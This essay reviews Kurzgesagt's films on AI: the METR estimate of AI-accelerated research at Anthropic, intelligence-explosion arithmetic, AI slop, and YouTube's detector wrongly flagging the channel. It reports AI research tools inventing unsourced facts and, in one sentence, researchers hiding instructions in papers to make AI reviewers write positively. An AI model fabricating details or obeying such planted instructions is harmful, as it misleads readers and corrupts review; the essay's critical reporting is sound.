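Whether such models understand anything is a separate question, which the narrator answers flatly even though it is disputed. No test of ability will settle it to everyone's satisfaction. The studio cites a paper by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguish using language fluently from using it to think and act in the world. They wrote that language models were surprisingly good at the first but "spotty" at the second, and that opinions "remain split".

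### AI research at double speed

The film's boldest idea has held up better. It got its first serious test in November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

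The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

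Even a firm factor of two would not amount to an intelligence explosion. At a steady double speed, ten years of progress takes five years, which is fast but finite. An explosion requires the speed itself to keep rising. Suppose that a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and that each further step of that size takes half as long as the one before:

- 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

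The total never exceeds a year, however many steps one adds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The acceleration may not compound, because good ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or researchers could run short of chips for their experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it did not show that the speed will keep doubling.

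Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself and that this would probably kill everyone. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about the question, also describes a calmer camp that sees the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier tools.

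Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

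The video got the direction of events right but part of the sequence wrong. It predicted that AGI would arrive before research sped up. At Anthropic, research sped up before anyone could point to a machine that does everything a person can, and people still run the research.

### Reviewers and sponsors

Three experts commented on the script. Jonathan Richard Schwarz was a research fellow in AI at Harvard. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Robert Miles, whom the studio lists as a doctoral student at Nottingham, is better known for his YouTube videos about AI safety. As with *The Last Human*, the studio chose people who know the ideas well rather than sceptics, and at least two of the three were already worried about AI.

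On the sources page, Kurzgesagt names Open Philanthropy as a sponsor of the studio and says it "had no influence on the content and messages of this video". It also says which of the organisations it cites received money from Open Philanthropy, and marks each of their works in the list. Most channels disclose less, but the disclosure is easy to miss because neither the narrator nor the video's description mentions Open Philanthropy. The description credits Brilliant, an online learning company, as the video's sponsor.

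The marks show where the funded sources matter. Of the four works cited for self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, two are marked: an interview from the Future of Life Institute and a list of questions and answers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both organisations campaign about the dangers of AI. The other two are papers by Gopal Sarma and Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's is called *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, but the studio quotes only his definition, and the film does not discuss limits.

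The passages quoted from the four explain what an intelligence explosion would be and why it might happen, but none contains a measurement. In 2024 there was little to cite besides such explanations. The lack of measurements is a bigger problem for this part of the film than the grants, since unfunded theorists would have supplied the same kind of evidence.

### Reception

The sharpest criticism came from people who think the subject is a distraction. In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a video from late 2025 or later, a software professional attacked Kurzgesagt, SciShow and Kyle Hill for presenting AI as an inevitable "god-like force". The critic argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention away from disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations.

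The critic's charge of inevitability is fair, given how the film ends, but the other charges fit the film less well. The narrator uses the phrase "a god in a box", but he calls the scenario hypothetical and also discusses job losses, propaganda and addictive social media. The critic also investigated ControlAI, a campaign group that sponsored some of the videos, but nothing connects the group to this film. A forum user who shared the critic's video approvingly still complained that the critic was "too busy hunting for whoever is paying".

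Nobody appears to have measured whether the film changed what viewers believe. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos by multiplying the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience and the message. Before those scores are applied, a million people who each watched half of this film would contribute about 8.4 million minutes. A viewer who finished the film and found it ridiculous would contribute twice as many minutes as one who was convinced but stopped halfway.

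It is also unclear how far the film reflects Dettmer's own opinion. The "we" in the script refers to the studio, and three outside experts contributed to it, so the film can't be treated as his personal statement about the risks of AI.

The narrator promised more videos about "these potential futures", but two later films on AI, from October 2025 and December 2026, covered other topics. *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (Kottke, 2026) describes the second as the studio's response to people who use AI to imitate its videos.

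## Kurzgesagt against AI-generated content, 2025 and 2026

The first of these two films came out on 7 October 2025 as *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, and the studio later renamed it *AI Slop Is Destroying The Internet*. In 2024 the writers had mentioned AI propaganda only in passing, before turning to superintelligence. This time they spent twelve minutes on existing AI, which the narrator calls "a very complex hammer" that doesn't understand what it is doing.

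Kurzgesagt distinguishes generative AI from programs for chess or face recognition, which typically take a narrow set of inputs and give a kind of answer their makers specified in advance. It uses "slop" for low-quality media that come largely from generative AI. Both "low-quality" and "largely" are matters of judgement. A film can be full of AI pictures without being slop, so counting AI-made videos doesn't show how much slop there is.

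### The brown dwarf experiment

When AI models appeared, the team hoped they would speed up research. Kurzgesagt's example is a planned video about brown dwarfs, or failed stars. The team paid for accounts with "all the AI models" and used their deep research tools, which search the web and write long reports with links, to produce dozens of pages. The team could trace more than 80% of the information to Wikipedia, scientific papers and proper articles. It found no source for the rest, which included the speed of storms on brown dwarfs and details of their interiors. Outside experts objected to the same details and asked where the studio had found them. The team concluded that the AI had invented or extrapolated the details to make the subject more interesting.

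Then the team read the better-looking sources in full. One was a news article, supposedly by a human journalist, that sounded like lightly edited AI text. A detection tool rated it a 72% match. A few weeks later the team came across a brown dwarf video on a fairly new channel. The video had hundreds of thousands of views and contained all the details the experts had rejected.

The narrator says this is "where the death of the internet begins". An AI invents a detail, and somebody who doesn't check it puts it in a popular video. The next AI to research the subject finds the transcript and cites it, so the detail now has a source. This is especially awkward for Kurzgesagt, because its own team sorted good information from bad by looking for sources.

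Four-fifths may sound like a decent result, but errors add up over a script. If each claim has an 80% chance of being traceable, independently of the others, a script with ten claims will seldom be clean:

- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Only about one in nine such scripts would be fully sourced, so the studio was right not to use the reports unchecked if its figure is even roughly correct.

The experiment is hard to evaluate. The narrator says the brown dwarf project is fake and condenses several real ones carried out over months, which makes it weaker evidence, though a better story. Viewers can't tell whether the 80% figure comes from a count or an impression, which models did worst, or whether a rival video really repeated every invented fact about brown dwarfs. The studio didn't publish the AI reports. A sourced claim can also be wrong and an unsourced one right, as the narrator admits. The experiment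 covers tools from 2025 or earlier, which he says may improve.

The team saw an AI invent facts and saw somebody publish them. It did not see a later AI cite the video, which the narrator only predicts. The news article is the closest evidence for that last step, but the claim that an AI wrote it depends on the detector. The studio acknowledges in its notes that no detector can prove who wrote a text, but the narrator still calls it "an AI article".

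DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) is better evidence that people publish invented facts on a large scale. It describes a coordinated network of channels that used synthetic presenters, fabricated headlines and AI-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one channel claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. An AI searching the web for news of Mykolaiv could easily find such a video, though it might also find reports that contradict it.

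The studio also cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models get worse. This is different from a model repeating a false claim it has just looked up, which can happen even if its training data are perfectly clean.

The narrator sees the same decline in science. Since chatbots appeared, words they often use have become much more common in papers, and one study the studio cites estimates that AI processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Some researchers had also hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. Hiding such instructions is dishonest, but the journalists who first reported the practice found only 17 such papers. The change in vocabulary is weaker evidence that papers are unreliable, since many authors use AI to correct their English, and a paper edited this way can still have good data.

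### How much slop there is

Early in the film, the narrator says that about half of internet traffic comes from bots and that most of these are destructive. The number comes from a company that sells protection against bots, as the studio notes. A larger problem is that it measures requests to websites, so it doesn't show how much slop exists or how much of it people see. A bot that copies prices or tries stolen passwords creates a lot of traffic without publishing anything, and when a million people watch an AI-made video, their visits count as human traffic.

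Huxiu's *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, reports the video-editing company Kapwing's estimate that more than 20% of the short videos YouTube recommends to new users are AI-generated. YouTube called Kapwing's report isolated and unverified. Forbes then played 200 short videos in a row on a long-established account and judged 35 (17.5%) to be AI-generated. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%, and these videos all came from one person's feed. Still, the two rough estimates are similar, and both suggest that AI videos are common but far from the majority.

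Advertising revenue explains much of the supply of AI-generated videos. Palazon, in *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*, cites an estimate that an Indian channel called Bandar Apna Dost earns $4.25 million a year from advertising. 404 Media found that AI-made history videos, most of them over three hours long and meant to help people sleep, were drowning out videos that historians spend weeks or months making. These channels compete fairly directly with Kurzgesagt.

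The film does not show that AI slop was killing the channel in October 2025. It gives no figures for lost views or income, and the narrator says only that channels like his will become unfeasible if AI takes most of people's attention. He also warns that slop could make people dumber, shorten their attention spans and deepen political divisions. In its notes, the studio concedes that these predictions rest mostly on commentary by journalists and industry experts, not on scientific research. It should have told viewers this in the film.

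Other sites were sympathetic. FlowingData (2025), which covers data visualisation, agreed that things didn't seem to be going well. *Kurzgesagt’s take on AI slop*, on duncan.dev, added that people had made slop for as long as the internet had existed, but that AI multiplied it.

### What "human-made" allows

The narrator promises that Kurzgesagt is "made by humans, for humans and it will remain that way". He says people will continue to research the films, check the facts with experts, and put their creativity into the illustrations and animations. "We would rather quit than make AI slop", he says. Kurzgesagt also says in the video's description that its videos "will always remain human-made".

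Kurzgesagt still permits some uses of AI. The narrator mentions two, AI programming tools for animation and AI as a "faster google alternative". He compares them to the align tool in Adobe Illustrator, which instantly lines up boxes that a designer would otherwise move one by one.

Some viewers called this hypocritical, because the narrator had just complained that Google's AI summarises websites instead of sending them visitors and that AI companies train their models on other people's work without paying. Others replied that his main complaint was about invented facts, which a team can avoid by using AI to find a paper and then reading the paper. They are right about accuracy, but this doesn't answer the complaint about payment, because a studio that pays for accounts is still giving a little support to companies whose way of building models it objects to.

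The comparison with the align tool also works better for code than for research. A designer can see at a glance whether the boxes line up, but someone who asks an AI for the most important papers on a subject can't see which ones it has left out.

This became a practical problem for Hank Green, another educational YouTuber and co-creator of SciShow and CrashCourse, in the summer of 2026. He used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about language. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) recounts that fans recognised it as something chatbots often write and suspected that he was reading an AI script. Green said he wasn't, but admitted using AI for research. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he apologised and planned to pause videos on his personal channel.

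Green had used ChatGPT for much the same purpose that Kurzgesagt allows. He said AI had quickly shown him papers he didn't know existed, but he regretted that it had kept him from finding his own ways into a subject, more than he regretted any errors. Kurzgesagt's fact-checkers can catch an invented storm speed, but they can't tell how a film would have differed if the writers had started somewhere else.

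### YouTube flags the superpredators

That same summer, YouTube's software mistook Kurzgesagt for the thing it had been complaining about.

In 2025 YouTube began acting against "mass-produced and repetitious" videos. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made reducing AI slop a priority for 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes him on efforts to "reduce the spread" of low-quality AI content. In March the company began testing a pop-up for viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like AI slop, according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. From May, YouTube used automatic signals to identify AI-generated content, with a prominent label for photorealistic videos and a less visible one for animation. Dellinger (2026) reports in *YouTube Cracks Down on ‘Off-Putting Content’ and AI Slop* that in July a YouTube vice president listed three kinds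 of video that can't earn money: generic and repetitive videos, off-putting and emotionally manipulative videos, and videos with AI personas.

Kurzgesagt first noticed odd swings in its views. One video did very badly, and the next, about microscopic superpredators, did worse. The second video's numbers were some of the worst in the channel's history, according to Kotzer (2026) in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*. Tagliaferri (2026) calls its performance the worst since 2013 in *Kurzgesagt accusato erroneamente di creare spazzatura IA da YouTube*. Yet the studio said people clicked on the video more often than usual, watched for longer and reacted well.

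The studio contacted YouTube, where, according to the studio, staff confirmed that automatic detection had wrongly classified the channel's videos as AI slop and limited their reach. On 31 July Kurzgesagt published a post titled "YouTube's AI Detection Kicked Us in the Face", in which it called its YouTube contacts helpful and open and said the bug was "hopefully" fixed for now. It made the superpredators video private, then removed it, and planned to upload a version with improvements and changes meant to avoid another penalty. By mid-August ATDb's *Have you heard?* (2026), a digest of news about online creators, had also reported that YouTube had corrected the mistake, "at least for now".

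YouTube appears to have made no public statement about the case, so the only account of what its staff said comes from Kurzgesagt. The good figures for clicks and viewing time are weak evidence by themselves. Both should rise if YouTube shows a video mainly to a channel's most loyal fans, who click more and watch longer, so they would look much the same after a fall in recommendations from any cause. But the studio had little reason to invent a confirmation that YouTube could have denied, and its post was friendly to the company.

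It also isn't clear which system made the mistake. The rules YouTube announced in May and July concern labels and advertising money, while Kurzgesagt complained about recommendations. Mohan's remark about reducing the spread of slop fits the complaint better, but it doesn't explain how YouTube decides what to hold back. vidIQ, a company that analyses the performance of YouTube channels, interpreted the case as a shadow ban, in which a platform limits a channel's reach without telling its owner. It also worried that creators might not notice such a mistake or be able to get help. Kurzgesagt had more than 25 million subscribers and contacts at YouTube, but a channel with 5,000 subscribers would probably have concluded that people didn't like its video.

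### Why a detector might confuse the original with the copies

One plausible explanation is that Kurzgesagt looks like its imitators. *Our video process* describes the studio's style as vector illustration, pixel-based illustration and infographics. Flat, minimalist drawing of this kind has become very common, and Kotzer notes that it has found its way into AI models. If engineers train a detector on examples of slop, and many of these have flat colours, simple rounded figures and a calm narrator, the detector may learn to treat these features as signs of slop because they help it classify the training examples correctly. It would then give Kurzgesagt's own videos a high score too.

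YouTube has not confirmed this conjecture, and the style may have been unrelated to the error. Kurzgesagt releases many of its films in several languages, which a program that detects near-identical videos could misclassify as mass production. Its presenters never appear on screen, and The Next Web reported in June that the campaign against slop was hurting human creators who don't show their faces. Several of these features could also have contributed to the error together.

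Even a good detector would make such mistakes regularly. Suppose that 17.5% of videos are AI-generated, as in the Forbes test, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human-made ones. Out of 1,000 videos:

- AI-generated and flagged: 175 × 0.90 ≈ 158
- human-made and flagged: 825 × 0.05 ≈ 41
- human-made share of all flagged videos: 41 ÷ (158 + 41) ≈ 21%

People would have made about one in five of the flagged videos. The error rates are hypothetical, but the problem is general, because people still make the large majority of videos, and even a small error rate would wrongly flag many of them.

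The same arithmetic applies to the 72% match from the brown dwarf experiment. Ten months before its post about YouTube, Kurzgesagt had itself used a detector's score to suggest that AI had written a journalist's article. This did far less harm, because Kurzgesagt named neither the article nor the journalist and had also noticed the familiar structure itself. But if the writers now think they can't trust a detector to judge their own films, they should also have less confidence in that part of the 2025 film.

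YouTube is also in an awkward position because its parent company, Google, develops AI models and has invested in Animaj, a children's entertainment studio that uses AI. In April 2026 YouTube gave makers of short videos a tool for creating digital avatars of themselves. Mohan has said that nobody wants a feed full of slop but that good ideas made with AI should have a chance. This is reasonable, but it means YouTube can't simply remove every video that a detector identifies as AI-generated. It has to judge quality, which is harder for software than detecting AI.

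### The pain of creation

Kurzgesagt's next film on the subject was about the imitators, who are presumably after profit. Jason Kottke shared it on 4 December 2026 in *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Head of Instagram Says He Has No Idea* that people were also using AI to copy comedians and artists, and that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called this a "tricky problem".

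Kurzgesagt calls the imitators' work "literal garbage" but says the threat extends far beyond the studio. It borrows from the American radio producer Ira Glass the idea that people who start to draw, write or animate often have good taste before they have much skill, so they can see that their own work is only OK. This hurts, but the studio thinks people grow creatively in the gap between knowing what is good and being able to make it, and that nobody becomes great without going through it. It says generative AI threatens to destroy this "Pain of Creation" because a beginner can now get a polished picture straight away.

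Some experimental evidence supports this, though not from art. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised maths. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody could use AI. The chatbot had helped them get the right answers without teaching them to do so themselves. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and largely avoided the loss on the exam.

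The second result is a problem for the stronger form of the studio's argument. It suggests that learners need to do the difficult step themselves, and that AI can help as long as it leaves that step to them. A beginner could ask an AI why a drawing looks stiff and then redraw it. Pain may often accompany practice without causing the improvement, and someone who enjoys drawing badly for three years presumably improves too. The percentages may not be similar for animation, because maths exams have right answers.

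The argument doesn't really apply to the imitators either, because someone who copies Kurzgesagt for advertising money isn't a young artist whose growth AI has interrupted. Beginners who would otherwise have practised are at risk, and they may lose more than the discomfort. Many illustrators learn while clients pay them for modest work. If clients get that work from AI, fewer beginners can afford to continue until they are good.

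People who defend AI as a tool see less of a threat. Palazon quotes Mohan as calling generative AI "a revelation" that could do for video what the synthesizer did for music. The studio makes a similar comparison with the align tool, and the two sides differ mainly over how much of the work a tool can do before its user stops being the author. A musician using a synthesizer still chooses the notes, and someone who spends a month correcting each shot of a generated video also makes many of the choices. Someone who only types "a Kurzgesagt-style film about black holes" leaves nearly all of them to the machine.

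Some critical viewers think Kurzgesagt is protecting its business. One complained that the studio had been keen on technological solutions until AI began copying its style, and another said that cute cartoons with a superficial voiceover were close to slop anyway. The studio does have a commercial interest. It aimed the 2025 film's calendar appeal at people who value human-made work over slop, so "human-made" is now part of what it sells. Copyright generally protects particular drawings and scripts rather than a style, so the studio can do little about imitators except persuade viewers that the difference matters. But people who make a living from animation are also likely to notice early when AI threatens it, and the studio had a real loss to complain about in the superpredators video.
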